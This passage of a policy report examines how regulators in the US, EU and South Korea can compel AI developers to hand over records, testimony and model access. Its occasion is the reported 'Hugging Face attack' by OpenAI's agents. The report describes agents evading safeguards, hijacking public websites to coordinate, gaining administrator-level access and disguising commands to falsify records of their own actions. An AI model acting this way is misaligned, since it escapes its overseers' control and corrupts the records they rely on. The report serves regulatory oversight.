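Outside investigators can also show that a disclosure was incomplete. OpenAI first acknowledged its models' part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about new evidence of a "more sprawling and significant campaign" to evade safeguards than the company had disclosed. According to the letter, agents hijacked public websites to coordinate with one another. Such activity can leave traces on sites that OpenAI does not control, where others may find them. But a senator's letter is an allegation and a set of questions, and the company can decline to answer.

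People outside an AI company can see only what reaches them, and they may not recognise it as the work of an AI model. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, the state's figure of more than 80 losses of control during testing came from OpenAI. Victims could hardly have supplied that number, because each sees only its own systems. The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, which only the company's records and staff could establish.

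## Compelling documents and testimony in the United States

An official who needs a developer's own records may have to compel the company to produce them. As of December 2026, no federal statute written for frontier AI gives any agency that power. Congress has bills on the subject but has not finished them. The latest draft of one, the FRONTIER Act, would expand the reporting of safety incidents. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), its sponsor was still rewriting the bill in November, perhaps without her Republican co-author.

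The White House has instead relied on announcements and voluntary promises. In October its new Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials co-chaired by the head of the FTC, told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Curi calls this a mandate, but no frontier AI statute sets a penalty for ignoring it. In September the White House had called a voluntary safety pledge by AI companies "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a company could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

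Investigators therefore use general powers, which legislators wrote with consumer fraud, congressional oversight or military supply in mind.

### The FTC's civil investigative demand

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Section 20 lets the FTC demand evidence about such practices before it sues anyone. The process has up to five steps:

1. The commissioners pass a resolution that allows compulsory demands on a given subject. A resolution can be broad. One from November 2023 covers products and services that use AI, or claim to, for ten years.
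2. Staff draft the demand and one commissioner signs it. The commissioners can't delegate the signature to staff, and no judge takes part. The demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that it may violate. It can call for documents, physical objects, written answers and oral testimony, and it can go to anyone who may hold relevant information, whether or not the FTC suspects them of anything.
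3. The recipient's lawyers meet FTC staff to discuss objections. Staff often narrow a request or allow more time at this stage.
4. A recipient that still objects can petition the Commission to limit or quash the demand. It has 20 days from service, or until the date for compliance if that comes sooner, unless staff extend the period. Filing suspends the duty to comply with the disputed parts. However, the petition goes to the same body that issued the demand, which seldom grants one. It also becomes public, so a company that wants to keep the investigation quiet has a reason not to file.
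5. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal district court for an order. Disobeying the order is contempt of court, but refusing the original demand usually costs a company nothing except legal fees.

Courts nearly always enforce these demands. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC does not need probable cause to believe the company broke the law. A company that objects to the burden generally has to show that compliance would seriously disrupt its business.

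The main advantage of a demand for checking a self-report is that the answers are sworn. The company must certify under oath that it has produced everything the demand covers, and a deliberate lie to a federal agency is a crime. The oath is less useful when the records are wrong. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack found that OpenAI's agents had explored ways to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained commands that the agents had successfully disguised, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). A company could hand over such a transcript in good faith and still mislead an official who took it at face value.

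### What the FTC can look for

The FTC investigates harm to consumers, but it has no general authority over the safety of AI models. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

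If a developer falsely states in a technical document that its test environment is isolated, the FTC would have to argue that the statement mattered to customers in order to call it deceptive. That is hard to argue, because few subscribers choose a chatbot based on how its developer isolates its tests. The argument is easier if the company repeats the claim in its advertising, which may be why the FTC asks for marketing materials.

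The FTC can bring an unfairness case without relying on any statement by the company, but it must show an actual or likely injury. It has already sued companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. If a developer's agents took personal data from another company's servers, the FTC might be able to apply the same reasoning to the developer. The FTC would have much more trouble bringing an unfairness case against a company that exaggerated its safeguards against theft of model weights if nobody had tried to steal them.

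The same limit applies to the demand, because the evidence must be relevant to a possible violation of consumer law. But courts interpret relevance broadly during investigations, so staff can probably obtain many safety records that would never support a lawsuit.

### The demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Curi's unnamed source said that each demand was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials.

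OpenAI responded that it would "engage constructively with the FTC", and early reports included no statement from Anthropic, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Accounts differ on who will have to testify. Curi's source said in mid-October that the FTC planned to compel top AI executives to testify, and The News International took this to mean executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI. On 26 October the agency sent testimony demands to Anthropic's executives. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that, according to a spokesperson, individuals at other AI companies had also received them, but the spokesperson did not name the companies. OpenAI was the only other AI company with a document demand by then, so some of these individuals may well work there. The FTC had not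 confirmed sending such demands to OpenAI's leaders, according to UA.News' *US FTC seeks testimony from Anthropic executives*, which relays a report by The Hill.

The demands of 26 October are the latest publicly known step. No petition to quash, enforcement suit or complaint has come to light. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing the same day and warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

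The FTC also plans to send demands to outside AI organisations. In September, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) named METR, the research organisation that helped examine the Hugging Face attack, as part of the investigation. It is unclear whether the FTC regards METR as a source of evidence or as a possible offender. METR could be a valuable source because two of its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and may have notes that OpenAI did not write. A confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse METR from complying with a demand. However, developers may let outside reviewers see less if they expect a regulator to collect the reviewers' files.

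### State investigative subpoenas

State attorneys general can usually investigate before they sue, under laws similar to the FTC's. California's law is unusually broad. Sections 11180 and following of its Government Code let the head of a state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction. The Attorney General heads the state's Department of Justice, so he or his deputies can subpoena documents and witnesses and require written answers without asking a judge first. If a company refuses, he has to petition the superior court, which applies much the same test as in *Morton Salt* and can punish continued refusal as contempt.

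SB 53 gives California's attorney general no subpoena power, but the Government Code does. Because he enforces SB 53, a Government Code subpoena can almost certainly cover records relevant to it, such as the network settings behind a claim of isolation. Unlike the FTC in a deception case, he doesn't have to show that the false statement would have influenced a consumer. California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI before it sued the company in November.

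Among the other states, only Alabama is publicly known to have subpoenaed a frontier developer over the 2026 incidents. Its Attorney General, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August as part of an investigation into whether the company violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. The subpoena requests all potentially relevant documents, data and information, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* reports that Marshall wants OpenAI to document its safety protocols, produce records of the models' behaviour and establish all the damage from the attack. States don't have to announce their subpoenas, so there may be others.

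Earlier in August, Marshall and 14 other Republican attorneys general had written to OpenAI, demanding that it preserve its records of the attack and stop the tests that led to it until it could show that it could run them safely. The letter could not compel OpenAI to do either. But companies delete logs on a schedule, and a company that destroys records after such a warning risks sanctions if the dispute reaches court. Such a letter is therefore a sensible first step for an office that will need weeks to draft a subpoena.

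An attorney general outside California may also have to persuade a court that the state has jurisdiction over a company based in San Francisco. If the company sells a chatbot to the state's residents, that should usually be enough to let the attorney general investigate the chatbot. A test of an unreleased model on the company's own network has a weaker connection to a state such as Alabama, unless the model did damage there.

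### Congressional subpoenas

Congress can investigate matters on which it might legislate, so its committees do not need a possible violation of consumer law to open an inquiry. But most congressional requests are letters, which a company can answer late or ignore.

In August a group of House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions about the Hugging Face attack, with a deadline of 24 August. OpenAI provided only some of the internal incident logs they wanted, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The Democrats were in the minority and could not compel documents or testimony. House rules give the subpoena power to committees, all of which the majority party controls, and many committees let their chairs use it alone. The headline of *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead says that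 only the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, could put the companies' chief executives under oath.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was better placed because he chairs the Senate Homeland Security Subcommittee on Disaster Management. On 9 September he sent Sam Altman a six-page letter with 16 questions. He asked why OpenAI had continued its tests after it saw signs of trouble, and asked for a list of every similar incident since the company's founding. The outside researchers had not tried to determine when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour. Hawley added that they had been unable to query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. According to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had already published a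 detailed report.

Hawley's letter set a deadline of 1 October, but it was not a subpoena. METR's president testified at his subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, which ended without agreement on next steps. Nothing public indicates that Hawley has subpoenaed OpenAI since.

To do so, he would have to follow the subcommittee's rules. Senate committees usually require the senior minority member's consent or a vote. The investigations of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, show how quickly a willing committee can act. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee authorised its chairman, by voice vote, to subpoena the Commerce Secretary if he failed to appear on 17 December, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers vow to subpoena Lutnick if he backs out of testimony*. In November three House chairmen gave Nvidia's Jensen Huang until 8 p.m. on the 13th to accept an interview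 or receive a subpoena, according to IANS's *House Republicans threaten former Nvidia chief executive Huang subpoena* (2026). The interview was scheduled for 1 December, so the threat seems to have worked.

If a company defies a congressional subpoena, either chamber can vote to refer the refusal for criminal prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. The Senate can also sue a private company in federal court to enforce a subpoena. It sued the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site, after he ignored a subpoena issued in October 2015. The Senate voted in March 2016 to go to court, and the judge ordered him to comply that August, ten months after the subpoena.

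Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress, and of the subpoena power, on 3 January 2027. Any subpoena a House committee issues before then will lapse with the old Congress, so a company could wait it out. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' promises of technology investigations. AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents is on the Democrats' list, according to Lau and colleagues.

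### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 allows him to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to require reports, to take sworn testimony, and to inspect a company's records, premises and property. Neither an FTC demand nor a congressional subpoena gives officials a right to enter a data centre. If a company refused entry under section 705, officials would probably still need a warrant, because the Supreme Court held in 1978 that most businesses can insist on one for a routine inspection, but they would not need evidence of a crime to get it.

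President Biden used section 705 for AI in his executive order of October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, models using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 53 later adopted. The reports were to cover training plans, the protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. Commerce began collecting information from developers in early 2024, and that September it proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports and follow-up questions. The rule would have produced more self-reports, but section 705, as worded, would also have let Commerce inspect premises to check them.

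President Trump ended the reporting duty when he revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had made the rule final. The revocation did not change the Act, so a president could order new reports or inspections without waiting for Congress.

Whether section 705 is still in force depends on how two clauses are read together. Most of the Act is temporary, and when Congress renewed it in 2018, it set an expiry date of 30 September 2025, which any later extension would move, for a group of provisions that includes section 705. Under section 705, however, the President keeps the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". On that wording, the power lasts until at least September 2027 even without another renewal. A company could argue that the two-year clause expired with the rest of the section. The President's position looks stronger, since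 the clause would otherwise have no effect, but a developer might still litigate it.

The President must also connect the inquiry to the purposes of the Act, which is easier for a model that could attack power stations or military networks than for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Officials must define the scope of the inquiry beforehand and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. Critics of the 2023 order said that Congress never meant the Act to support routine supervision of software companies, and no court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

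### Trade secrets and privilege

A developer can object to any of these demands on the ground that the material contains trade secrets, but this rarely defeats a demand from an agency. Judges tend to respond by limiting who sees the material, and they may allow redactions or require the agency to warn the company before passing documents on. The FTC Act already bars the agency from publishing trade secrets, and it exempts compelled material from public records requests. The FTC may still share documents with other law enforcers who promise confidentiality, and it can't refuse a congressional committee, though it must tell the company about the committee's request. Congress isn't bound by the agency's duty of secrecy.

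California's Evidence Code recognises a privilege for trade secrets, except where it would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. A company that used the privilege to hide a false safety claim would risk a judge applying that exception.

Attorney–client privilege is a stronger objection. It protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and an investigator usually can't overcome it by showing a need for them. It does not protect the facts discussed in them. An OpenAI employee on call on 27 June could refuse to say what she later told the company's lawyers about letting the evaluation continue, but she would have to say when she saw the monitoring alert and what she did. The company must also list the documents it withholds, with enough detail for a judge to assess the claim of privilege.

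Privilege disputes are likely over a company's internal report on an incident, which often contains the best account of what went wrong. Companies commonly hire technical investigators through their lawyers, hoping that privilege will cover the findings. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to give such a report to customers who were suing it over a data breach. The bank already had a contract with the investigators for similar work, and it had given the report to about 50 employees and four regulators. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even if it had not expected a lawsuit. Other courts have protected reports when the company ran a separate investigation for its lawyers.

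A company that shares a privileged document with one agency can also lose the privilege against everyone else. In 2012, the federal appeals court that covers California refused to make an exception for documents shared with the government. A developer that voluntarily gives regulators its lawyers' analysis of an incident may therefore have to give it to victims who sue, which gives companies a reason to share less.

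The Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination protects individuals but not companies, so an executive can refuse to answer questions that might expose her to prosecution, while her company must still produce its records. The same is true before Congress, but committees maintain that attorney–client privilege doesn't bind them and decide case by case whether to accept it.

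## Compelling information, model access and inspection in the European Union and South Korea

Unlike American investigators, the European Commission has powers written specifically for general-purpose AI models, in force since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can talk to a company, demand documents, test a model and request changes, normally in that order. The AI Act doesn't require every step, but it sets conditions for some.

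These powers apply to a model's provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the market under its own name. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that models already on the market when the duties began, on 2 August 2025, have a transition period until 2 August 2027. Until then, a company could answer questions about an older model by saying that its duties for that model have not started yet.

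### Structured dialogue

The AI Office can invite the provider to a "structured dialogue" before requesting information, model access or changes, and it needs no particular grounds to do so. Before an access request, the talks can cover the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing risk. They can help officials find out which records exist, and so which to demand later.

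A provider can decline a dialogue, and Article 101, which lists the conduct that the Commission can fine, doesn't mention refusing one. Its fines for incorrect or misleading information concern answers to formal requests, so it's doubtful that the Commission could fine a company for saying something untrue in a meeting. An official who hears an important claim in a dialogue should therefore put the same question in writing under Article 91.

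### Requests for information

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that providers must already keep, and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance with the Act. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation. Its request must give the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement, can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

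The Commission could use this power to check a developer's claim that a test environment is isolated. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks. Network settings and records of outgoing connections are relevant to that duty, so the Commission could demand them as additional information. It would have more trouble demanding the same records for a model that the Act doesn't cover.

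Article 91 is narrower than the FTC's civil investigative demand in some respects. The Commission can send a request only to the provider, while the FTC can also demand evidence from a cloud company or an outside evaluator. Article 91 doesn't provide for testimony, so officials can't use it to question the provider's engineers. A lawyer may answer for the provider, which remains responsible for any error, and nobody has to swear that the answer is complete.

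### When the Commission can test a model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the Board's consent.

1. It wants to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, and the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
2. It is investigating systemic risks at EU level from a model that the Act classes as having systemic risk. An alert from the scientific panel is a typical reason to start, but the Act doesn't require one.

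On the compliance ground, the Commission has to ask for information first. If a provider sends a long, detailed answer that officials suspect is false, officials would have to argue that information they can't verify is insufficient. That seems a reasonable reading, but a provider could contest it in court. For the most capable models, officials can avoid the argument by opening a systemic-risk investigation, which doesn't require a prior request for information.

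The AI Office can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. Article 92 covers access through an API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The access request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

### What an access decision can demand

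The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. An access decision must specify the conditions, the time limit, and the technical means, tools and components that the provider has to make available. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. Without such a minimum, a provider could formally comply while offering an interface too slow for the evaluators to finish their tests.

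The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. Besides an API, it can include:

- internal access to the model;
- source code;
- model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while someone is interacting with it.

The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the regulation does not limit access to those levels. The provider must also make sure that technical or other constraints don't materially impede the evaluation.

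Each type of access helps evaluators check different claims. The public API alone lets them do little more than any outsider can. With the weights and enough computing power, they can run the model without the filter to see what it would do, or train it further to see how easily its refusals can be removed. Access to the hosting infrastructure lets them test the network controls around the model. If the developer rents its machines, the decision binds the developer but not the cloud company, so the developer would have to arrange access with that company.

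For anything that happened before the test, officials would still need records, which they would normally seek under Article 91.

Article 2(3) of the regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access, where necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the evaluators' prompts might work out which weakness they had found and fix it before they reached a conclusion. Even with logging disabled, the provider knows which connection it set up for the Commission and could in theory give that connection a better-behaved version of the model. Access to the weights and the hosting infrastructure would make this substitution harder to hide.

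A provider has fair reasons to object to this power. Companies use access logs to detect attempts to steal model weights, and without them a provider would have little evidence to dispute the evaluators' account of a test. It can argue from the words "to the extent necessary" that some security logs should stay on, perhaps held by someone who doesn't report to the product team. The regulation has no rule for settling that disagreement. Providers can also ask for more time, but they must apply before the deadline and give reasons.

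### Who counts as an independent expert

When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, governance, management, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider, including the one under evaluation, over at least the previous 12 months. Earlier evaluation work for the Commission is another factor, though the regulation does not explain how it would affect an expert's independence from a company. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert.

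A strict reading of the contract test would exclude many of the people best able to do the work, because much of the outside experience in testing frontier models belongs to organisations that got access from developers under some agreement. METR, which got access from OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack, would probably have to explain that relationship even if the Commission wanted it to test another company's model. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as thin.

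The Commission can find experts through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or take them directly from the scientific panel. Experts must declare their interests and maintain security arrangements for what they see. A provider may object to an expert, but the appointment ends only if the provider "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. This standard should prevent a company from stopping an evaluation by raising doubts about each expert in turn. The Commission can also end an appointment if the expert's circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence, or if they fail to protect confidential information.

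### Requested measures and interim measures

Article 93 lets the Commission request action from AI providers where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its general duties, such as keeping technical documentation. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about one. It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, without any further condition. Although the Act calls these "requests", the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

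The Commission therefore cannot use the clause on systemic risk to demand better safeguards on the basis of documents alone. Even if a company's own incident log shows that its monitoring failed, officials must first evaluate the model.

The Commission may hold another structured dialogue before requesting measures. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, a procedure Christoph compares to settlements in EU competition cases. Binding commitments could make later statements easier to check because they can be much more specific than the Act. For instance, officials could check whether a company had kept 12 months of connection records as promised.

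The implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, such as stopping a model from going on the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The legal basis for interim measures may be open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act, which let it set arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. A provider could argue that a power to keep a product off the market is more than a procedural arrangement and that only the EU's legislators could create it. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that interim measures only let it do so earlier. No court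 has decided the question.

### The requests sent in August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests in the fourth week of enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before EU authorities, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right if Euractiv reported them three days earlier.

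Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how they protect their models against theft by people or AI, and how they monitor the models' use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. Not every such developer received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

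Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, it wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a summary, but checking its accuracy is much harder and would take a further request or an evaluation.

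Later reports are less clear about how many companies received each set of questions. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received requests across the two subjects. In October, Arab48 described officials reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about safety and security. Euractiv's more detailed account suggests that most of the 30 received copyright questions. The Commission has not published the recipients' names or said how many received the security questions.

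The legal status of the requests is also slightly odd. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems such as chatbots, a company may ignore a simple request and must reply only to one made by formal decision. Under Article 91, which covers models and makes no such distinction, the provider "shall supply" the information. Euractiv reports that companies must answer but that the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone for silence, which may just be how it prefers to proceed. A provider fined after ignoring only the first letter would probably argue that the title made a reply optional.

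Virkkunen spoke again about information requests at a summit in Dublin in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October, says OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests over their models' intrusions into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring of use) closely match the August questions, so these were probably the same requests, although the report doesn't confirm this.

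The only public result is that companies have replied. Nothing indicates that the Commission has ordered access to a model, opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, or concluded that an answer was false. Arab48 notes that a request doesn't imply an infringement. The Commission seems to be preparing for evaluations. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

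### Whether officials can enter a company's offices

EU competition officials can arrive at a company's offices without warning, copy its files and seal its rooms. Articles 91 to 93 give the AI Office no such power over the provider of a model. Even when the AI Office seeks access to hosting infrastructure under the implementing regulation, the provider grants that access after receiving a decision, and the deadline gives it time to prepare.

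A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, part of the Digital Omnibus package, added inspection powers for AI systems. The Act distinguishes a model, such as GPT-6 Astra, from a system built on it, such as a chatbot. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The new powers over these systems, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, let officials enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records on any medium, ask staff for explanations, record the answers, and seal premises. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary, and officials must get a judge's authorisation where national law requires it.

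These inspections can probably be unannounced. Article 75a refers to a power to make "unannounced on-site inspections" under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on product safety checks. The AI Office must notify the national authority beforehand, but it need not tell the company the subject and purpose until it conducts the inspection. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the inspection powers in an earlier draft as comparable to those in competition law.

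A system inspection has to concern the rules for systems, such as the ban on manipulative AI or the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. A false statement about how a developer protects its model weights would normally breach the rules for models. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* treats the two sets of rules separately, with the Commission supervising models under a separate article. An official who suspected a false statement about weights therefore could not lawfully use a chatbot inspection to enter the developer's premises.

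If officials found a document about model security during a genuine chatbot inspection, the Commission might be able to use it to enforce the AI Act's rules for models, because Article 75a limits the use of collected information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole Act. A company would surely object, and the EU courts would have to decide. Article 75a also lets the AI Office order a company to preserve data relevant to a system, but the provisions on models contain no equivalent.

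An inspection may find little, because the power extends only to premises in the EU. The main American developers have offices in cities such as Dublin, but most of their safety staff work in the United States. An inspection's value would therefore depend largely on whether officials could demand records held abroad that employees in Dublin can open. The Commission has tried this under other laws. In 2024, in a foreign subsidies case, it inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded staff emails stored in China. In an interim ruling, the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand.

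### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act applies weakly to models that developers use only internally, because its duties fall on providers that place models on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments kept this limit. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, includes the exemption for research and development.

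According to Arab48, Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and there is support for this too. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can arise before the model's release. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, and count the provider's later work on it, before or after release, as part of the same model. Both positions can be true, because once a provider places a model on the market, its duties cover how it developed and tested that model. If a developer never places the model on the market, there may be no provider, in the Act's sense, to hold responsible.

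Whether the Commission can demand records about an internal prototype could therefore depend on how the company made it. If OpenAI had built one by further training a model it already sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that the two were the same model and demand records about both. If the prototype came from a new training run, that argument would fail, and the Commission would have to wait until OpenAI released it. Only OpenAI's training records would show which was true, and the company might say that the Commission had no right to ask for them. The Commission could answer that it needs at least enough information to tell whether the Act applies, and a court might well accept that.

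The Hugging Face attack raises this problem. Most of the activity came from an internal model, but Boursorama reports that the attack involved two OpenAI models. If the other was on the European market, the Commission could ask how OpenAI had contained it, and much of the answer would apply to both because they were in the same test. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to a headline that Euractiv links to, although a company can file a notice as a precaution without conceding that it had to. The Commission did not comment when Heise asked about specific model versions and their availability in the EU, according to etailment.

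Developers can also keep a finished model out of Europe. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) reports that the Commission spent the spring of 2026 trying to get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, while OpenAI offered access to a comparable model of its own. A Commission spokesman said that once its powers began in August, it would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos. But if Anthropic had supplied no one in the EU, the Commission would have had little basis for an access decision. A release to even a few selected European customers would probably count as placing the model on the market, because the Act's definition covers commercial supply even when it is free.

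### South Korea's power to enter and inspect

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 40, the Ministry of Science and ICT can demand materials from an AI business or send officials to investigate if it discovers or suspects a violation of certain duties, including the safety duties of frontier developers, or receives a complaint about such a violation. The officials may enter the company's offices and workplaces and examine its books, documents and other items if the investigation requires it.

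The Act covers companies that develop and supply AI and companies that offer products or services using it. Article 40 applies to the rules on labelling AI-generated content, the duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, and the Article 32 safety duties for very large AI systems. The safety duties cover systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California, that also meet tests of technical advancement and risk. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, have arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry.

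A ministry official who doubts one of these submissions can therefore ask for the files behind it and, if necessary, visit the company to read them. California's Office of Emergency Services has neither power when it doubts a developer's summary. South Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice of a visit, unless notice would defeat the purpose, for example because the company might destroy evidence.

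The power is weaker against the American companies that train most of the models above the threshold. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or its users, but officials have no right to enter offices in the United States. Foreign companies above certain levels of revenue or daily users must appoint an agent in South Korea, whose duties include submitting the safety results, but the agent might hold only a copy of the submission. The Act also doesn't say clearly whether the safety duties cover a system that a company uses only internally, although the ministry could argue that they do because the Act refers to the whole life cycle.

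The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, running until at least January 2027, in which it will not impose fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. Even after that, the maximum fine will be 30 million won, about $20,000. The Act imposes this fine for disobeying an order to correct a violation and has no separate fine for refusing to let inspectors in.

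## Ordering an outside audit

Officials who obtain a developer's records still have to make sense of them. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers studied the Hugging Face attack using about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's agents, most of them very long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. An attorney general could subpoena the same files, but a lawyer in that office might be unable to tell whether they supported the company's account.

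In an outside audit, someone with the right skills reads the company's records, may also test its systems and question its staff, and gives an opinion on whether the company's claim is true. A yearly audit may turn up a problem that nobody outside the company had thought to ask about, whereas agencies usually issue subpoenas when they already suspect something. But auditors can't compel anything themselves, so what they see depends on their contract with the company or on a law that requires the company to let them in.

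### The audit duty that California dropped

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2030, to report on whether they had followed their own safety protocols. Legislators removed this requirement in early September 2025, around the same time they narrowed the whistleblower protections.

All that remains is the question about third-party evaluators in the transparency report, and a developer can lawfully answer that they took no part.

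### Illinois

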